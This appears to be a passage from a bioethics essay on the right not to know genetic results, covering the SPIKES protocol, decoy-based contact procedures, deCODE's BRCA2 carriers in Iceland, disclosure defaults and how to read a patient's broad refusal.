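Doctors faced this problem long before genome sequencing. In *Offering Truth*, the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman (1993) discussed families who ask a doctor not to tell a patient that he or she has cancer. He proposed that the doctor offer the diagnosis, rather than force it on the patient or hide it, by finding out how much the patient already understands and wants to know. A patient who says "talk to my son" has made a choice that the doctor can respect. Under this approach, the doctors treating Sunstein's father would have asked him what he wanted to hear, and whom they should talk to, before telling his wife about the tumour.

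SPIKES, a widely taught method for breaking bad news, makes this routine. Baile, Buckman and colleagues (2000) set out its six steps in *SPIKES – A Six-Step Protocol for Delivering Bad News*. The doctor arranges a suitable setting, finds out what the patient understands, asks how much they want to know, gives the information, responds to the patient's feelings and agrees on a plan. If the patient doesn't want details, the doctor offers to answer questions later or to speak to a relative.

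In the invitation step of SPIKES, the doctor asks how much the patient wants to know after something has been found, so how much the question reveals depends on when doctors ask it. Suppose 30% of patients who have a certain biopsy turn out to have cancer. If the doctor asks all the patients with cancer how much they want to know, but only one in ten of the others, a patient who is asked should raise their estimate of having cancer from 30% to 81%. SPIKES is a method for giving bad news, and if a doctor follows it only when the news is bad, patients can infer the bad news from being asked.

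The wording of the question can also reveal the result. One sample question in SPIKES asks whether the patient would like all the information, or just a sketch of the results and more time on the treatment plan. A patient with a clear biopsy would not need a treatment plan. Baile and colleagues also suggest discussing disclosure when the doctor orders the test, which is better because neither doctor nor patient knows the result yet.

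For a patient waiting for a biopsy result, some leakage is hard to avoid and may not matter much. The patient knows there is a result and has come to hear it. The woman with hearing loss isn't expecting news about dementia, so she would learn far more from the same question.

### A procedure for asking late

The findings that most need to be concealed, such as an untreatable dementia, are usually not urgent, and most people want to hear about the urgent ones. A laboratory that has to ask after finding something can use this to decide how to ask.

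1. **Check the result and the file.** A second test should come before any contact, because nobody can take back a false hint. If the person has already given an answer that clearly covers the finding, the laboratory should follow it without asking again.

2. **Decide how long the question can wait.** Gold and Green recommend giving participants regular chances to change their minds. If a laboratory does this by writing to everyone once a year, it can hold an untreatable finding until the next letter, which will be six months away on average and will reveal nothing. If a treatable finding can't wait that long, the laboratory can use decoys. With nine for each carrier, the Boston biobank would have sent 2,930 letters instead of 293, and each recipient's chance of having a finding would have been 10%. If a variant causes dangerous reactions to anaesthetics and the carrier is about to have an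 operation, someone should simply call.

3. **Keep the results from whoever does the asking.** The people who send the letters and take the replies should not know who has a finding. Everyone should get the same reminders on the same dates, because extra reminders for carriers would undo the work of the decoys.

4. **Ask for the detail now.** The letter should ask separately about treatable and untreatable conditions and offer everyone the same exceptions. Without decoys, silence would reveal an untreatable condition to a carrier who had refused only that kind of news. With nine decoys per carrier and the chances in the earlier example, someone who gave the same answers and heard nothing would have only a 2.7% chance of an untreatable condition.

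5. **Be honest about who gets the letter.** It should say that most recipients have no finding, if that is true, and give the approximate share. "Yes", "no" and "ask me later" should take equal effort to choose.

6. **Send matching replies.** Everyone who refuses everything should get the same acknowledgement, whether or not the laboratory found something. People who accept only some kinds of news should hear either the result or "we have nothing to tell you of the kind you asked about". If the laboratory told people without any finding that they were completely clear, the others could work out what it was withholding.

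7. **Disclose in steps to those who said yes.** The counsellor should first explain what each step will reveal, so that the person can choose where to stop before hearing anything. If someone does stop, the counsellor should ask whether they already know about the condition, are too busy at the moment or don't want to hear more. Someone who is busy may welcome another call in a few months, but a person who doesn't want to know should not get one.

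## What to do when there is no answer or the answer does not fit

A laboratory can follow that procedure only if it has the time and the legal right to contact people. Otherwise, it may have a serious result about someone who was never asked what they wanted to know. It may also have an answer that does not seem to fit the finding, such as a broad refusal that covers a treatable cancer.

### The carriers nobody asked

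deCODE Genetics, a company in Reykjavik, has collected DNA from about 160,000 Icelanders for research, nearly half the population. About 0.7% of Icelanders carry the same harmful mutation in the BRCA2 gene. A working group described the consequences in Velferðarráðuneytið's *Nýting erfðaupplýsinga í einstaklingsmiðuðum forvörnum* (2018), a report for the welfare ministry. About 70% of women with a BRCA2 mutation develop breast cancer, compared with 12% of women in general, and the shared mutation causes about 20 cancers a year in Iceland.

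Most people who gave samples had signed forms stating that deCODE would not tell them individual results (Stefansdottir, Thorolfsdottir and colleagues, 2020, *Web-based return of BRCA2 research results*). Other carriers had never joined a study. Iceland's family trees are so complete that deCODE could work out from relatives' DNA who else probably had the mutation, the Pulitzer Center reported. When critics objected, its chief executive, Kári Stefánsson, told a journalist that the estimates were "just conjectures about people, hypotheses" (repeated in The Scientist), but he still thought carriers should hear about them.

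Stefánsson called contacting the carriers a clear duty. In a talk that the Icelandic medical journal Læknablaðið covered, he compared it to moving people out of the path of a natural disaster, which the authorities do with or without consent. He also said that many young people at risk never look for the information because they feel immortal. The comparison with disasters is weaker than it sounds, because a mutation that raises the risk of cancer over decades usually leaves time to ask people what they want, which an eruption may not.

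Iceland's Directorate of Health decided in 2011 that nobody should tell the carriers. It thought that telling them would require new consent and a new blood test, that some people might not be interested, and that it would damage participants' trust in researchers. It also wanted counselling available and the health service ready. It feared that the result would enter people's medical records and affect their insurance. Several of these objections have little to do with a preference not to know, and a better-funded health service could have met them.

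The public seemed to agree with Stefánsson. *Viðhorf íslenskra kvenna til erfðaráðgjafar og erfðaprófa á BRCA1 og BRCA2 stökkbreytingum* (2018) surveyed 1,129 women at a cancer prevention clinic in Reykjavik. Almost all wanted researchers to use existing data to inform carriers, although half worried about insurance. Women who attend such a clinic have shown that they want early warning of cancer, so the survey probably overstates public support. It also provides no way to identify the few carriers who would object.

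### Three ways of reaching them

The ministry's working group considered three methods. Stefánsson was a member until he resigned in August 2017.

The first option was presumed consent, under which officials would run a publicity campaign, then identify the carriers and contact all of them except those who had asked not to know. Carriers who missed the campaign would have received the news without a chance to refuse it. The group concluded that data protection law did not permit this approach. It also doubted that a special law would survive a challenge, because Iceland's constitution protects health information.

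The second was to contact a larger group that included every carrier, with the non-carriers as decoys, and ask each person whether they wanted their result. The working group thought this had the same legal problem, since someone would still have to look up personal data to decide whom to contact. The group it gave as an example, people with a family history of breast cancer, would also have missed many carriers. When Stefansdottir and colleagues later asked carriers, 57% knew of no family history of cancer. Writing to every adult in Iceland would have avoided both problems.

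The third was a website where people could log in, read about the mutation and request their result. The working group chose this one because nobody would learn anything without asking. It also recommended a waiting period in which people could change their minds.

deCODE opened its own website in May 2018, the month of the report. Petrone (2018) writes that the company did so after its other efforts to reach people at risk had failed. By the end of May 2019, more than 46,000 people had registered, or 19% of adults of Icelandic origin. About 34,000 had a result waiting, and 352 of them were carriers. If 0.7% to 0.8% of adults have the mutation, Iceland has about 1,700 to 1,900 adult carriers, so the website had found roughly a fifth of them in a year. At least 40 of those it found already knew.

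Some of the remaining carriers also knew already from hospital tests. Others may have preferred not to know, may never have heard of the website, or may not have got round to using it. As with the telephone call in North Carolina, the fact that people did not ask for the information is poor evidence that they refused it.

Even people who had asked for the news often found it hard to hear. Of 85 carriers who described their feelings to the hospital's counsellors, 54 reacted negatively and 26 positively. One compared the result to a death sentence. Many later said they were grateful, so being upset doesn't necessarily mean a patient didn't want the news. Staff thought women who had used the website were more distressed than those who had come through ordinary counselling, perhaps because nobody had prepared them. An unexpected letter would probably cause even more distress.

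### How things stand in Iceland

Iceland's health ministry made rules in 2019 for telling research participants about their results, but repealed them on 2 January 2020 (Heilbrigðisráðuneytið, *Reglugerð um brottfall reglugerðar um tilkynningar til þátttakenda í vísindarannsóknum á heilbrigðissviði*, 2020). According to a draft resolution of February 2026, researchers may still inform only people who have agreed in advance (Heilbrigðisráðherra, *Tillaga til þingsályktunar um einstaklingssniðna heilbrigðisþjónustu*, 2026).

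The draft gives an example of how arbitrary this can be. Both deCODE and the Icelandic Heart Association have studied inherited high cholesterol. The association had consent to tell carriers, but deCODE had not included telling carriers in its application to the ethics committee. The study a carrier joined may therefore determine whether they can start treatment before the disease does any damage.

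The health minister expects the default to change when Iceland adopts the European Union's regulation on health data. People would then hear about important findings unless they had opted out, but only if researchers obtained the results after the law changed. For older results, including deCODE's existing BRCA2 data, the draft proposes another website where people can give consent. The draft also includes a pilot project on breast cancer, planned for 2027.

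A second draft, *Reglugerð um tilkynningar til þátttakenda í vísindarannsókn á heilbrigðissviði* (2026), is dated 29 April and would take effect on 1 October. It would require researchers to ask new participants whether they want to hear about serious, treatable risks, and to inform only those who say yes. A blank answer would therefore count as a no, whereas the planned European system would count it as a yes.

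### Choosing a default

Berkman would avoid most of these problems by not asking. Before a test, doctors would tell patients that the laboratory looks for and reports a standard set of high-value findings. A finding would belong in the set only if there is strong evidence that the variant causes a serious disease, and medicine can prevent or reduce the harm. A patient who objected unprompted would receive thorough counselling, and the doctor would honour the refusal if it stayed firm. Doctors would still ask people for whom treatment may make little sense, such as those who are dying or who reject medical care on religious grounds.

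He cites a survey of nearly 5,000 people in which 98% wanted to know about preventable, life-threatening conditions. He also points out that if a scan happens to show a possible tumour, the doctor doesn't ask whether the patient wants to hear about it. He thinks there should be a good reason to treat genetic results differently. UK Biobank, a large British research project, does treat the two differently. According to The Wire's *The Right to Know, or Not Know, the Data From Medical Research*, its participants agree to receive no genetic results, but those who have scans must agree to be told about anything suspicious.

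Most of the Dutch research centres described in *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* (Bunnik, van Bodegom and colleagues, 2017) had a similar condition for scans. But telling everyone by default does good only if the findings are worth knowing. One centre referred about thirty people with small cysts in the pituitary gland to a specialist. None of them had a hormone disorder, and the centre stopped considering such referrals useful.

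The strongest objection to Berkman's proposal follows from his own argument that patients don't read consent forms closely enough to tick the right box. If so, many won't read the notice about the default either, and their silence is no better evidence of what they want than a careless tick. He can reply that mistakes under his default are less harmful. Suppose that 10,000 people have a test, that 250 of them have a treatable finding, and that 2% would rather not hear. If the laboratory tells everyone, five people get unwanted news. If it asks first, and 1% tick the wrong box, two or three people miss news they wanted. Berkman's default does less harm if missing a treatable disease is more than about twice as bad as being told about one unwillingly. I find that plausible for a preventable cancer, although the 1% error rate is invented.

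The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics tried a stricter version of this idea. In 2013 it recommended that laboratories look for a minimum list of treatable conditions whenever they sequenced a patient's genome or exome. It advised against asking patients whether they wanted the results, arguing that doctors have a duty to warn. Most bioethicists who responded opposed this, and one group called it "paternalistic overreach". In 2014 the College accepted that patients could opt out before the laboratory received their sample.

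Disclosure remained the College's default, but patients could now refuse it. The laboratories that use its list don't all have the same default. At Baylor Genetics, for instance, patients have to opt in to secondary findings as a whole, so a patient who doesn't answer gets none.

All of this concerns treatable conditions, but Schaefer and Savulescu (2018), in *The Right to Know*, propose a default that covers other findings. Under this default, researchers should report a finding if it is in the participant's medical interest. If it isn't, they should report it only if participants are likely to understand it. Suppose a variant doubles the risk of a rare disease from 0.5% to 1%, and people who hear this tend to conclude that they will probably get the disease. Researchers should withhold this finding because it would leave participants with a less accurate picture of their health. A finding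 that a man is not a child's biological father meets the requirement because anyone can understand it.

Schaefer and Savulescu start from the right not to know. If people may refuse information because it is theirs to control, they should also be able to get it, even when no doctor can use it. That is a good argument for offering more information, but it is incomplete as a rule for people who have never been asked, because a person can understand a fact and still not want it. Huntington's disease is easier to explain than a slightly raised risk of diabetes, but someone may still not want to know about it. Schaefer and Savulescu mostly avoid this problem by having researchers offer the choice at the start of a study, but this doesn't help once the study is over. In Iceland, testing carriers' relatives revealed a few cases of apparently mistaken parentage, which the BRCA2 website had not asked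 anyone about.

### A broad refusal that covers a treatable cancer

Berkman describes a patient who has genome sequencing for a suspected rare disorder and ticks a box to refuse incidental findings. The laboratory then discovers that the patient has a high risk of a hereditary colon cancer, which is treatable if found early but nearly always fatal if found late. The patient's doctors have four options.

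They can follow the refusal as written and say nothing. Mirshekari and Zargari defend this by comparison with medical treatment. The law lets people refuse treatment even when they will die without it, so it should also let them refuse information. A group of bioethicists whom Berkman quotes likewise held that patients may refuse findings "even if potentially lifesaving". The comparison isn't exact, because someone who turns down an operation usually knows what is wrong with them, whereas this patient doesn't know there is a cancer risk to consider. But some people do understand what they are giving up, and a policy of ignoring their refusals would wrong the very people the box is meant for. In the NIH registry, for example, 34 people who remembered refusing did so again after a fuller description.

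The doctors can instead interpret the refusal by its likely purpose. If the patient had written on the form that her mother died of dementia, the doctors could reasonably conclude that she was probably trying to avoid news of dementia, and tell her about the cancer. Without such a clue, doctors who want to tell her can easily find a purpose that allows it. One safeguard is to give the form and a list of a dozen conditions to two colleagues who don't know the result, and ask which conditions the patient meant to refuse to hear about. If they disagree about hereditary colon cancer, the refusal's purpose is too unclear to justify telling her.

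A third option is to apply an exception that the form stated in advance. The exception could read: "If you say no, we will still tell you about a risk of a fatal disease that doctors can usually prevent. Tick here if you do not want to hear even about that." People who refuse because they fear hopeless news would then still hear useful news, and people who want to hear nothing can say so. The exception also reveals nothing about a patient's results, because everyone sees the same form. It has to be narrow enough for two specialists to agree on what it covers, and it can't help patients who have already signed a form without one.

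Finally, the doctors can tell the patient anyway. The news may save her life, and her distress may well be mild and pass. Berkman adds that doctors who have to keep quiet about a preventable cancer suffer too, but he rejects forcing information on someone who is deliberately avoiding it. The policy would also make the choice less meaningful for everyone else, since the hospital would ignore a refusal whenever it found something important. Some patients might then avoid the test altogether.

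Counselling a patient who refuses could catch many mistakes, but it should happen when she refuses, before the analysis. An offer of counselling after a finding would itself hint that something was found, as the first step of staged disclosure does.

Some of Berkman's critics suggested that if a patient declines the extra findings, the laboratory shouldn't look for them. This avoids the conflict entirely, since nobody has to keep a secret. Refusing also leaves the patient no worse off than if she had never had the test. The approach doesn't work when the finding turns up during the search for her main diagnosis, or when she refuses after the analysis.

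Professionals disagree about what to do in such cases. In *Perspectives of researchers, science policy makers and research ethics committee members*, Musvipwa, Wonkam and colleagues (2024) asked people who conduct or oversee genetic research in Africa about a very similar case, in which a participant had refused all incidental findings and the researchers then found a high risk of a hereditary cancer.

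| Should the researchers tell the participant? | Respondents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitely | 16 | 27% |
| Probably | 17 | 29% |
| Probably not | 13 | 22% |
| Definitely not | 10 | 17% |
| Unsure | 3 | 5% |

A small majority of respondents would have overridden the refusal. Only 59 people answered this part of the online survey, which the researchers circulated through their own networks, so it shows little about African professionals as a whole. Most respondents (77%) also wanted researchers to seek consent both at enrolment and again after a finding, although the second request would reveal much of the finding.

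### Relatives

The patient's siblings may each have a 50% chance of carrying the same cancer variant. If she never learns about it, they may not either. Some philosophers conclude that she has no right to remain ignorant. Rosamond Rhodes, for example, holds that a person with a duty to learn something can't also have a right not to learn it.

Davies replies that the duty to know and the right not to know concern different people. The patient may owe it to her relatives to find out, while her doctor owes it to her not to tell her against her will. In his example, a man who hides his infertility from his wife, who wants children, is doing wrong, but it isn't his doctor's job to make him tell her. Davies adds that a doctor usually can't know whether a patient has a good reason for refusing. The doctor may warn her in general terms about the risks of not knowing, but should give the same warning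 to everyone who refuses.

This distinction explains why we may not be allowed to tell people something even if they ought to know it. It doesn't settle the colon cancer case, because Davies also lets doctors override the right not to know when necessary to prevent serious harm to others. A preventable cancer in a sister could qualify. A doctor might try to warn the sister directly, but the sister would probably talk to the patient. The Icelandic minister's draft would go further by treating families, rather than individuals, as the patients of doctors who deal with genetic disease.

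### Why the breadth of the refusal matters

The main argument for overriding a refusal is that the person may not have meant it to cover this finding. This is much more likely if they ticked a box refusing information about a broad category than if they refused information about the disease by name.

Suppose hearing about the colon cancer risk is worth +10 to someone who wants to know, and a share *s* of the people who gave a particular refusal would want this result after all. Telling all of them does more good than harm only if the unwanted news harms each of the others by less than 10 × *s* / (1 − *s*).

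| What the person refused | Share who would want this result | Telling does more good if unwanted news costs less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Incidental findings" | 50% | 10 |
| "Treatable cancer risks" | 20% | 2.5 |
| "Hereditary colon cancer" | 5% | 0.5 |

The first share roughly matches the proportion of NIH refusers who later accepted, and the other two are guesses. If the patient refused a broad category, telling them is better unless unwanted news is as bad as a missed warning. If they refused a specific, named fact, even a small harm from hearing it makes it better not to tell them. Someone who believes that patients have a right to refuse won't accept this kind of averaging, but they also have to decide what the patient refused, and a ticked box for a broad category doesn't settle that.

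The African survey described only a participant who had refused all incidental findings. It would be useful to repeat it with a participant who had refused findings about hereditary cancer by name, because I expect far fewer professionals would override that refusal.

A refusal of a specific result can still be out of date or based on a mistake. A man may have refused to hear about hereditary colon cancer because he thought nothing could be done, or before a new treatment arrived. The remedy is to send corrected information to everyone who refused that result and let them answer again. If he has watched his brother go through treatment for the same cancer and still says no, his doctors have no grounds to reinterpret his refusal. They could override it only by arguing that his relatives' safety, or his own, matters more than his choice.
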